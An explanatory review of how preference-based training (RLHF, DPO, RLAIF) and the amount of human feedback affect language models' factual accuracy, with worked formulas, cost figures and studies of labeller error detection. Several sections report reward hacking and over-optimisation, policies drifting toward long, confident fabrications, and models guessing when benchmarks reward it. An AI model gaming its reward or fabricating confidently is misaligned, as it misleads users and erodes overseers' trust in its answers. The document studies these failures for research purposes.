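# How the amount of human feedback in preference-based training affects factual accuracy

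## How preference-based training works and how factual accuracy is measured

Preference-based training is a late stage in building a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and similar assistants. In the first and longest stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text from an enormous body of writing. Developers then collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label marking the better answer in each pair, and adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. When people supply the labels, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so developers also use labels from other models or from automatic fact checks. How preference-based training affects the accuracy of a model's factual claims is an open question, since a label records which answer the labeller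 preferred, which may not be the one with fewer errors.

### From a prompt to a trained model

Pretraining gives a language model a poor incentive to get facts right. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) shows this with the question of where Yo-Yo Ma was born. A model that almost always replied "idk, probably Paris?" would nearly always be correct, but it would have a high loss (the penalty that training minimises) whenever the training text had any other reply. A model that spread its probability over many phrasings and many places, including Antarctica, would probably have a lower loss. Preference-based training can in principle do better, because developers choose what to reward.

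Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, divide the usual procedure into three phases. It begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT): the developer gathers good example answers, here short biographies, and trains the model to imitate them. Next the developer samples two answers from the SFT model. Suppose they are these:

- Short answer: "Yo-Yo Ma is a cellist, born in Paris in 1955."
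- Long answer: "Yo-Yo Ma is a cellist, born in Paris in 1955 to Chinese parents. He took up the cello at ten, attended the Juilliard School and graduated from Harvard. In 1998 he founded the Silk Road Project, and he has recorded with the violinist Lang Lang."

The long answer contains two errors. Ma in fact started the cello at four, and Lang Lang is a pianist. A labeller who looks nothing up may well choose it anyway, because it is fuller and reads well. Tone matters too. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) cites evidence that assertive wording skews the rate of errors annotators perceive. The dataset keeps only the prompt $x$, the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$, not the reason for the choice.

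To turn such choices into a number that training can maximise, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model of comparisons:

$$\Pr(y_1\text{ beats }y_2)=\sigma(d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}},\qquad d=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$$

The left side is the probability that the labeller prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$. The reward $r(x,y)$ is a hidden score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $d$ is the difference between the two answers' scores, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on $d$. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

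Nobody can observe the hidden score, so the developer trains a second network, the reward model $r_\phi$, to estimate it. This is often the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_R=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\,[\log\sigma(g)],\qquad g=r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)$$

Here $g$ is the gap between the two answers' estimated scores, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average, in this case over the dataset of pairs $\mathcal{D}$. The loss falls as the reward model scores preferred answers further above rejected ones. Once fitted, it can score answers that no person has read, which is how a limited stock of labels stretches over a whole training run.

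In the reinforcement learning phase the language model, now called the policy $\pi_\theta$, generates answers and receives the reward model's scores. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\theta$ is the policy's adjustable parameters. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting point, normally the SFT model. The KL divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only on answers like those it was trained on.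 Without the penalty, the policy would drift towards answers that score well because of some quirk in the reward model, a failure known as reward hacking.

This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to one. The exponential has a consequence for factual accuracy. Suppose labellers pick a confident answer over an otherwise equal hedged one 55 times in 100. Under Bradley-Terry that is a reward gap of only 0.2. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of the confident answer against the hedged one by $\exp(0.2/0.1)$, or about seven. A slight lean among labellers can become a strong habit in the model.

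Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same solution without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the last equation round to express the reward in terms of the policy, then put the result into the Bradley-Terry formula. The awkward constant $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels, and what remains is a loss on the policy itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)\Big]$$

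Each fraction is the answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. Minimising the loss raises the first fraction relative to the second, most strongly for pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. DPO is simpler to run than reinforcement learning, but it uses the same labels. If the labeller chose the long biography, the update favours the whole text, including the false claim that Lang Lang plays the violin.

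### Four things that "accurate" can mean

Factual accuracy is how closely an answer's claims agree with the facts, while truthfulness means avoiding false statements. For example, if a model is asked where Ma was born, "I don't know" is a truthful answer, but it gives no accurate information.

Faithfulness is agreement with a source text given to the model, such as an article to summarise. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a summary of a Reddit post that put the author's age at 20, when the post neither mentioned nor implied an age. The summary would be unfaithful even if the author really was 20, and a faithful summary of a post full of false claims would repeat them. Researchers use the word "hallucination" for both unfaithful and factually false output, which makes results hard to compare without knowing what each test checked the output against.

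A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the claims it holds with 80% confidence are true. A model that is often wrong can still be perfectly calibrated if its confidence is low enough. Calibration provides a usable signal of when to abstain, that is, to decline to answer or admit ignorance. One version of Tian and colleagues' method relies on that signal, using the model's own confidence in place of an outside source.

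### What the main tests measure and miss

TruthfulQA, a benchmark from 2021, has 817 handwritten questions in 38 categories, meant to draw out falsehoods that people commonly repeat. Marking free-form replies takes labour, so Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, used a multiple-choice version with four or five options per question and took the share of correct choices as the truthfulness score. This method is easy to carry out and repeat, but random guessing scores 20 to 25%, and the format doesn't let the model abstain. Picking a true sentence from a list is also a different task from writing a page without false ones.

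Short-answer tests with abstention let a model decline to answer. Each question has one brief correct answer, and a grader marks each reply as right, wrong or not attempted. If one model attempts all 100 questions and gets 60 right, and another attempts 50 and gets 45 right, the first gives more correct answers but also gives 40 wrong ones, compared with 5 from the second. Which model is "more factual" depends on how heavily errors are penalized, so a single accuracy figure from such a test is hard to interpret without the abstention rate. Short-answer tests also miss errors that build up in longer text. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found clearly lower precision in the later parts of biographies than in the earlier parts.

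Their own measure, FActScore, is for long answers. It splits an answer into atomic claims, short statements with one piece of information each, and checks each claim against a chosen source. The score of an answer $y$ is its factual precision:

$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}_y|}\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}_y}\mathbb{1}\big[\mathcal{C}\text{ supports }a\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{A}_y$ is the list of atomic claims, $|\mathcal{A}_y|$ is the number of claims, $\mathcal{C}$ is the source, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the source supports the claim and 0 otherwise. A model's score is the average over the prompts it answers. The original study asked models for biographies and used English Wikipedia as the source. Models of that time scored poorly when people checked their claims, with 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which had a search engine.

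Strictly speaking, FActScore measures whether Wikipedia supports a claim. Min and colleagues searched the wider web for 30 claims about obscure people that had failed this check and found support for 3 of them. Relying on Wikipedia is tolerable for biographies but would be less so for a contested subject.

Precision also rewards brevity. The two Yo-Yo Ma answers show it, with a third version that keeps the long answer but deletes its errors:

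| Answer | Atomic claims | Correct | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| Long | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Long, errors deleted | 8 | 8 | 100% |

The short answer scores 20 points higher than the long one but gives the reader five fewer facts. It also scores the same as the corrected long answer, so precision alone cannot distinguish a model that has learned to drop its mistakes from one that has learned to say very little. Min and colleagues describe a biography of Mary I of England that had high precision but never explained how she got back into the line of succession and became queen. The average also excludes abstentions, and ChatGPT declined to write 14.2% of the biographies, compared with 0.5% for InstructGPT. Min and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the abstention rate and the average number of claims alongside the score.

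Another weakness is that the method assumes every claim matters equally, a premise still listed in *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark the importance of 1,913 claims from model answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. Only a quarter of the claims directly answered the question. One answer falsely stated that there is normally a fee for calling an ambulance in Japan, and correctly added that the number is 119. An answer with that one false claim and ten correct asides like the phone number would have a precision of 91%. Niwa and colleagues also date each label, because the answers to 46% of their questions can change over time.

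Min and colleagues automated this checking with a system that retrieves Wikipedia passages and has a language model judge each claim. For ChatGPT's biographies, the best variant estimated 58.7%, almost exactly the human figure. On single claims, however, it scored only 70.5 out of 100 on F1, which combines the share of its "unsupported" verdicts that were right with the share of unsupported claims it caught. The average was still accurate because mistakes in both directions cancelled out. Such mistakes matter little for ranking models, but they matter more when the score decides which of two answers to one prompt becomes $y_w$, because a single pair contains far fewer claims over which they can cancel.

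VeriScore, a later tool, also extracts and checks claims, but it searches the web for evidence, so it can handle subjects beyond biographies. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, point out that such methods cannot reliably compute recall, the share of relevant facts that an answer covers, because nobody can list all of those facts. Checking claims also doesn't establish that they are relevant, so a model that gave the same accurate encyclopedia article in reply to every question would score very well. The original VeriScore code takes about two minutes per answer, which is a serious obstacle if training needs a score for every answer the policy generates.

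### What it costs to have people check facts

Human fact-checking becomes expensive at the scale of training data. Min and colleagues paid freelance fact-checkers $15 to $25 an hour, or about $4 per biography. Tian and colleagues report that a professional in that study needed roughly 9 minutes to check one biography, and that checking 505 of them cost about $2,000. Their own experiment was small and used one kind of prompt, but it trained on ten sampled biographies for each of 296 people. At the same rates, human checks of those 2,960 texts would have taken about 440 hours and cost almost $12,000.

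The price of checking claims by hand has not obviously fallen since 2023. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim in 2026, or roughly $85 per answer, since their answers averaged 11.3 claims. The 2023 biographies cost 10 to 15 cents per claim. Much of the gap comes from how thoroughly the claims were checked. In the newer study, three professional annotators judged every claim against candidate pages from across the web, while in the older one, a single annotator checked most claims using Wikipedia. Annotators work faster when they search less. Those working on *MUCH* (2025), a multilingual set of model claims, judged about 350 claims an hour. Labeling the full set by hand would still have taken an estimated 100 hours, so OpenAI's models labeled it instead, for about $50.

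Automatic checks also cost money. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), a test of how hard machine-written misinformation is to verify, the cheapest text generators wrote an article for about 0.1 US cents, while checking it automatically cost over 20 cents, mostly in search fees. The automatic check still cost around a twentieth of what a human check of a biography cost in 2023.

An ordinary preference label costs far less than any of these human checks because the labeller usually looks nothing up. "Human feedback" can mean a quick opinion on a whole answer or a documented verdict on each claim in it, and what is lost by collecting less feedback depends on which kind is cut.

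### Four ways of using less human judgement

The simplest way to use less human feedback is to collect fewer labels. People still compare answers and the formulas stay the same, but the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ is smaller. The reward model then has less to learn from, and random errors in the labels affect it more.

A second method, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), replaces the human labeller with a model. Lee and colleagues give an off-the-shelf language model instructions, the text and two candidate answers, then derive the label from the probabilities it assigns to the replies "1" and "2". Because models tend to favour an answer for its position, they run the comparison in both orders and average the results, which gives a soft label such as 0.6 to 0.4. A reward model trained on these labels then guides the policy as in RLHF. In direct RLAIF, there is no reward model, and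 the labelling model scores each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. Lee and colleagues estimate that AI labelling costs less than a tenth as much as human annotation.

Developers can also reserve human labelling for selected cases, typically those where the current model is least certain or where automatic labellers disagree. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports prices for a different task, detecting hate speech in TikTok comments. At 8.3 cents per human label, a selected set of 530 comments cost $44 and a full set of 3,800 cost $316. An AI label cost about a tenth of a cent. Selecting cases this way is a particular risk for factual accuracy, because when all the automatic labellers confidently make the same error, their labels agree and no person checks them.

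Finally, people can stop labelling training pairs and instead write the criteria beforehand or audit the labels afterwards. In Anthropic's 2022 work on harmlessness, a written rubric guided the model that compared the answers. People also set the criteria when a fact-checking program picks the preferred answer by counting supported claims, since they decide what counts as a claim and which sources to trust. As an example of auditing, *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025) used GPT-4o to mark the false passages in a multilingual set of answers, at an estimated cost of $535, and then compared its marks with those of human annotators on 100 random English samples. With this approach, human effort no longer grows with the number of pairs, but a flaw in the criteria affects every label, and a sample of 100 will reveal it only if it is common.

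## What theory says about more labels and better labels

A developer can cut human feedback by collecting fewer labels or by spending less care on each one, and the two cuts do different damage. The difference shows up once three scores for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ are kept apart:

- $r_{\text{true}}(x,y)$ measures how factually correct the answer is.
- $r_{\text{human}}(x,y)$ is the hidden score behind the choices of a labeller with limited time, which the Bradley-Terry model calls $r$.
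- $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the reward model's estimate of the labeller's score, and the policy trains on this estimate.

The distance between what the policy trains on and the truth has two parts:

$$r_\phi-r_{\text{true}}=\underbrace{(r_\phi-r_{\text{human}})}_{\text{learning error}}+\underbrace{(r_{\text{human}}-r_{\text{true}})}_{\text{judgement error}}$$

More labels reduce the learning error but not the judgement error, because a reward model with unlimited data would reproduce the labeller's choices exactly, including the mistakes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) makes much the same distinction. Besides the mismatch between a reward model and its labels, it describes a mismatch between the labels and what people want, for instance when labellers pick an option that only appears to match their intent. The distinction also applies to DPO, which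 fits the policy directly to the labels.

### When extra labels make the result worse

The judgement error can be large enough that extra labels lower accuracy. An example with invented numbers shows where that begins. Suppose one answer in a pair contains a factual error and the other doesn't. The labeller spots the error with probability $d$ and then picks the accurate answer. A labeller who misses it goes by style, and picks the wrong answer with probability $q$. If the wrong answer is the fuller and smoother one, like the long biography of Yo-Yo Ma, $q$ is above one half. The accurate answer wins with probability

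$$p=d+(1-d)(1-q)=1-q(1-d)$$

which exceeds one half only if

$$d>1-\frac{1}{2q}$$

At $q=0.7$, the labeller must catch at least 29% of errors for the labels to favour the accurate answer on average. The last column below gives the chance that a majority of 101 independent labels favour the accurate answer.

| Chance of spotting the error ($d$) | Chance of picking the wrong answer otherwise ($q$) | Detection needed | One label right ($p$) | Majority of 101 right |
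|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.29 | 44% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.29 | 51% | 58% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.38 | 68% | over 99.9% |

In the top row, a single label is right 44% of the time, but the majority of 101 labels is right only 11% of the time. With 1,001 labels, the majority would be right in fewer than 1 in 10,000 pairs. A developer with these labellers would get more accurate verdicts by buying fewer labels. In the middle row, 1,001 labels raise the majority's accuracy only to 74%, so a small improvement in detection (from 0.3 to 0.6, for example) helps more than a tenfold increase in labels, even if the wrong answers also become more attractive.

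Developers rarely collect 101 labels for one pair, but a reward model pools labels across many similar pairs, so the same arithmetic applies to a recurring kind of error. At $p=0.44$, Bradley-Terry gives the erroneous answer a reward advantage of 0.24. With $\beta=0.1$, the best policy multiplies the odds of the erroneous answer by about 11. At $p=0.68$, it multiplies the odds of the accurate answer by about 1,900.

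This model overstates the benefit of large numbers of labels in one respect, because it treats labellers as independent. If all of them believe the same myth in 30% of pairs, a majority vote can be right at most 70% of the time, however many labellers there are. Some evidence suggests that labellers' mistakes do lean in a common direction. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) took two datasets of human feedback and filtered out the annotators who contradicted themselves most. If those annotators' inconsistency had been random, removing them should have left the averages roughly unchanged, but the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. These were value judgements, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably do better at comparing answers of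 clearly different quality, but a subtle factual error is not a clear difference to a labeller who looks nothing up.

Labellers also catch some kinds of error more often than others, and $d$ is only an average. Suppose half the errors are glaring and labellers catch 60% of them, while the other half are obscure and labellers catch none. The average $d$ is still 0.3, and with $q=0.7$ the average $p$ is still 0.51. But $p$ is 0.72 for the glaring errors and 0.30 for the obscure ones, so training on many labels teaches the policy to avoid glaring errors and favour obscure ones. Training may then lower $d$, because the errors that remain are the ones labellers miss. Wen and colleagues looked for this effect in a 2024 experiment with human evaluators.

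The example also leaves out other complications, such as labellers who mistake true statements for errors and pairs in which both answers contain errors. It does show that the value of extra labels depends on how often labellers detect errors, which has to be measured for each kind of labeller and each kind of error.

### What more labels do buy

If labels do favour the better answers, the remaining question is how many are enough. Gao and colleagues isolated the learning error by replacing the human labeller with a reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which let them compute the "human" score of any answer. They had it label 100,000 comparisons and set a tenth of these aside for testing. They trained other reward models, mostly much smaller, on the rest. They then optimised answers against those models using either reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$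 sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest.

As optimisation went on, the trained reward model's score kept climbing, while the score from the stand-in labeller rose, levelled off and fell. This is over-optimisation, a form of reward hacking. For best-of-$n$ sampling, Gao and colleagues fitted the stand-in's score with

$$R(K)=\sqrt{K}\,\big(a-b\sqrt{K}\big)$$

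where $K$ is the KL divergence from the starting model, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the reward model. The $a$ term is the early gain and the $b$ term is the damage that overtakes it. The score peaks at $\sqrt{K}=a/2b$, and at four times that divergence the whole gain has gone. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve with a logarithm in place of the last $\sqrt{K}$. In their setup the KL penalty worked much like stopping the training early and did not raise the score attainable at a given divergence, though they warned that this result might be sensitive to the settings they chose.

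With fewer than about 2,000 labelled comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that point, more comparisons gave a higher final score and less over-optimisation. Four passes over the same comparisons gave no improvement, while one pass over four times as many did substantially better, so the gain came from the new labels. Gao and colleagues could not find a simple formula for the effect of dataset size, and their models were from the GPT-3 generation.

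Four years later, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence budget of $K$, the best achievable gain in the labeller's score grows roughly as

$$\text{gain}\;\propto\;\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}$$

If the quality of answers follows a bell curve, the best of $n$ answers is expected to lie about $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations above the mean. A set of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ answers and carries no information about the quality of the rest, so labels alone can't support a bigger gain than picking the best of $2M$. Picking the best of $n$ also moves the policy by a divergence of about $\log n$, so a cap on divergence limits the gain too. The lower of these two limits determines the largest possible gain. A developer should therefore raise the cap on divergence as $\log M$ grows, because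 a tighter cap would waste labels and a looser one would risk over-optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the labeller and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, against 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the exact shape remains uncertain, but both curves imply steeply diminishing returns. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, cutting 300,000 comparisons to 30,000 would reduce the gain by only about a tenth.

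For the learning error, at least, that is probably good news for anyone who wants to collect fewer human labels. However, the experiment trained no policy and only selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already generated. It also had no judgement error, because it treated the labeller's score as the truth. In one version, random noise changed 33.6% of the labels and the curve kept its shape. But random noise averages out as labels accumulate, whereas a labeller who consistently favours fluent errors gives the same wrong signal each time.

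### Why a single score favours length and confidence

The reward model gives each response a single score, which the policy can raise by producing responses that are more accurate, longer, or more confident in tone. The training objective rewards the same increase in score equally, whichever of these changes caused it.

Reward models favour long answers partly because of learning error. Gao and colleagues describe a dataset in which longer answers are always better. A reward model fitted to it may learn to reward length without limit, well past the point where extra text helps. They had seen policies produce very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. More varied labels can fix this error. But if labellers themselves like long answers, more labels only make the reward model learn that preference more accurately.

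How much accuracy suffers can be worked out for a simple case. Suppose the labeller's score is $w_a$ times accuracy plus $w_\ell$ times length. Measure both features in standard deviations across the starting model's answers, let them follow a bell curve, and call their correlation $\rho$. The formula for the best policy in the previous section then shifts average accuracy by

$$\frac{w_a+\rho\,w_\ell}{\beta}$$

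For factual answers, the correlation between length and accuracy is likely to be negative, since a longer answer goes into details that the model knows less well. Min and colleagues found that the later parts of biographies were less precise. With $\rho=-0.5$, training lowers accuracy as soon as labellers give length more than twice the weight of accuracy. This can happen even if every labeller cares about the truth. Even where the shift in accuracy is positive, it may be small in practice. A model can change an answer's length or tone without any knowledge, but if all of its answers draw on the same patchy knowledge, one standard deviation of accuracy isn't much.

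The same calculation works with confidence in place of length. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) claims that a reward that values verbosity and confidence above accuracy moves the policy towards detailed fabrication, and that RLHF rewards confident responses whether or not they are correct. The first claim follows from the mathematics, but the second is too general because the outcome depends on the weights, and a labeller who checks facts carefully has a large $w_a$.

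### Grading that rewards guessing

Confidence matters most when the model doesn't know the answer and must either guess or admit it. The best-known account of that choice concerns tests, not preference labels. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that models keep making things up partly because the usual scoring rewards it. An earlier version of the argument appeared in the preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025).

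Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model whose guess has probability $c$ of being right expects $c$ points from guessing and none from abstaining, so it should guess however small $c$ is. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points, guessing pays only when

$$c-(1-c)L>0,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad c>\frac{L}{1+L}$$

The break-even confidence is 50% with a penalty of one point, 75% with three points, and 90% with nine. Of ten popular benchmarks examined in the preprint, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded rubric that may still score an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a fabrication.

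On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered nearly every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues also had four leading models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy in all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself, so that a model can guess only when guessing is harmless. Some fact-checking rewards apply a related idea during training by giving credit for abstention.

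The detection example also shows how strictly a preference labeller grades guesses. Suppose a correct guess always beats "I don't know". If the guess is wrong, the labeller catches the error with probability $d$, and otherwise prefers the guess for its style with probability $q$, so a wrong guess wins with probability $q(1-d)$. With $d=0.2$ and $q=0.7$, a wrong guess wins 56% of the time, so guessing wins more often than not even for a model that is certain to be wrong. With $d=0.6$ and $q=0.8$, guessing wins more often than not once the model is about 26% confident. Even this fairly careful labeller is more lenient towards guesses than a test with a one-point penalty for wrong answers.

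The break-even arithmetic is not new, and nobody seriously disputes it. The Algorithmic Bridge newsletter post *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* remarked on its familiarity when the preprint came out, and Kalai and colleagues themselves call error penalties a classic approach. It is less clear how much of the guessing in real models the argument explains. Benchmark scores are not part of the training loss, so they influence models through developers, who choose data, methods and models with the scores in mind. That is plausible, but the safeguard experiment shows which option a score favours and doesn't measure how developers respond. GPT-5-mini is some evidence against a strong version of the claim, since OpenAI released it even though it abstains often and this lowers its accuracy.

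Kalai and colleagues argue that better search tools will not bring accuracy to 100%, because some questions, such as an unlisted birthday, will stay unanswerable, and guessing on those still carries no penalty. Their analysis fits long answers less well because it classes each reply as right, wrong or abstaining, so a biography with one false claim in fifty counts as an error, just like one that is false throughout. A stated penalty for wrong answers helps only if the model's confidence is reasonably well calibrated, since a model that assigns 90% confidence to its mistakes will still give those answers at any threshold below 90%.

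They also don't blame preference training in particular. The preprint cites evidence that RLHF, RLAIF and DPO have reduced some falsehoods, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. A labeller has a fair chance of recognising those errors, but is less likely to recognise errors about obscure facts. The theory in both versions implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Preference labels can teach such a model to abstain, but a label comparing two wrong dates doesn't supply the right one.

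### Correcting many AI labels with a small human audit

The remaining option is to have people label a few examples carefully and let a model label the rest. Simply mixing the human labels in with the AI labels achieves almost nothing, because the AI labels far outnumber them. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the human labels to estimate the error in the AI labels, then subtracts it.

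In another invented example, a developer has 10,000 pairs in which one answer contains a planted error, and wants to know how often human labellers would choose the accurate one. An AI judge chooses it 66% of the time. People then label 200 of the pairs, drawn at random, and disagree with the judge on 20. The person picks the accurate answer in 14 of those, and the judge does in the other 6. People therefore chose the accurate answer in 8 more of the 200 pairs than the judge did, a difference of 4 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 70%. Mixing the two sets of labels together without this correction would have given 66.1%.

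The standard error, which measures the uncertainty from sampling, combines the two sources:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.66\times0.34}{10{,}000}+\frac{0.10-0.04^2}{200}}\approx 0.023$$

That is 2.3 points, compared with 3.2 for the 200 human labels alone. Without the judge, people would have to label about 400 pairs to reach the same precision. Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the audit, so another 10,000 AI labels would barely reduce it.

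The benefit depends on how often the AI judge and the people disagree. With the same net shift, the benefit disappears at about 21% disagreement. At 24%, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 3.5 points, which is worse than the audit alone. Giving the AI labels a little under half weight would reduce the standard error to 2.9 points, so even a mediocre judge's labels provide some information if the developer discounts them properly.

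Xia and colleagues apply the same subtraction to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{corrected}}=\mathcal{L}^{\text{AI}}_{N}-\big(\mathcal{L}^{\text{AI}}_{n}-\mathcal{L}^{\text{human}}_{n}\big)$$

The first term is the average loss over $N$ pairs with AI labels. The bracket is the average difference in loss between human and AI labels on the $n$ audited pairs. If the audited answers came from a different model, each audited pair is also weighted to correct for the mismatch. The bound on how far the trained policy falls short of the ideal one has a part that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$ and a part that shrinks as $\sqrt{\nu/n}$, where $\nu$ is the rate at which human and AI labels disagree. A smaller audit is therefore enough when the AI judge agrees with people more often. Estimating the weights can add further error.

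Xia and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels at random to imitate a poor AI judge, then restored the original label for a fifth of the pairs. On a task of writing positive film reviews, ordinary DPO on the mixed labels beat the starting model 83.9% of the time. The corrected version reached 93.3%, close to the 96.1% from a full set of clean labels. The method clearly works on errors of this kind, but random flips aren't biased toward long or confident answers. The "human" labels in the film-review task also came from GPT-4o-mini, and the tests measured sentiment and win rates, not factual accuracy.

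For factual accuracy, an audit this small still does little about rare faults, and the correction moves the AI labels towards the auditors' judgement even if that judgement is poor. If the auditors are the hurried labellers who prefer the accurate answer only 44% of the time, the procedure will pull a judge that was right 66% of the time down to their level. The small sample makes it affordable to hire better auditors. At the $4 per biography that Min and colleagues paid for a documented check, checking both answers in 200 pairs would cost about $1,600, compared with $80,000 for all 10,000 pairs.

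## How well annotators, reward models and AI judges detect factual errors

Preference labels favour accurate answers only if labellers notice enough of the errors. Researchers can measure error detection without training a policy, by showing people or models answers with known errors and counting how many of the errors they catch.

The detection rate is the share of errors that the labeller marks, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct claims that the labeller marks as errors. Many studies report only accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, which can be high even when the detection rate is low. If 85% of the sentences in a test are true, a labeller who approves every sentence is 85% accurate but detects no errors.

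### What crowdworkers miss

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested ordinary labellers, all native English speakers recruited through the website Prolific. The labellers saw pairs of answers to requests for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they liked. A separate group checked each answer for ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes, repetition and refusal of a reasonable request. The two groups judged 900 texts, most of them written by four language models and the rest human-written references from the datasets.

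The annotators agreed much less about factual errors than about refusals. Their agreement on Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when annotators always agree, was 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals. Annotators can recognise a refusal by reading the answer, but they usually have to look something up to find a factual error.

Hosking and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals had the largest effect and factual errors a much smaller one. Raters may have noticed factual errors and forgiven them, or they may have missed them, and the regression doesn't show which. It may also understate the effect of factual errors, because the error marks are unreliable and random noise in them pulls the estimate towards zero.

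The error checkers also gave overall scores, which reflected the errors more closely than the first group's scores. Asking labellers to look for errors before they choose an answer may therefore make their labels depend more on accuracy, but it can't help with errors they miss.

Overall impressions also affected judgements about facts. As an attention check, some pairs included an answer to a different prompt. Annotators had been instructed to judge the facts regardless of the request. They rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong more often.

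A second experiment tested the effect of tone, using 1,500 new answers. Hidden instructions told the models to write in a cautious, uncertain way, or to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Since a change of tone could also change the number of errors, Hosking and colleagues marked 300 of the answers themselves as a reference. With refusals removed, the two sets of marks gave these rates of answers containing a factual error:

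| Tone of the answers | Rate according to crowdworkers | Rate according to the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

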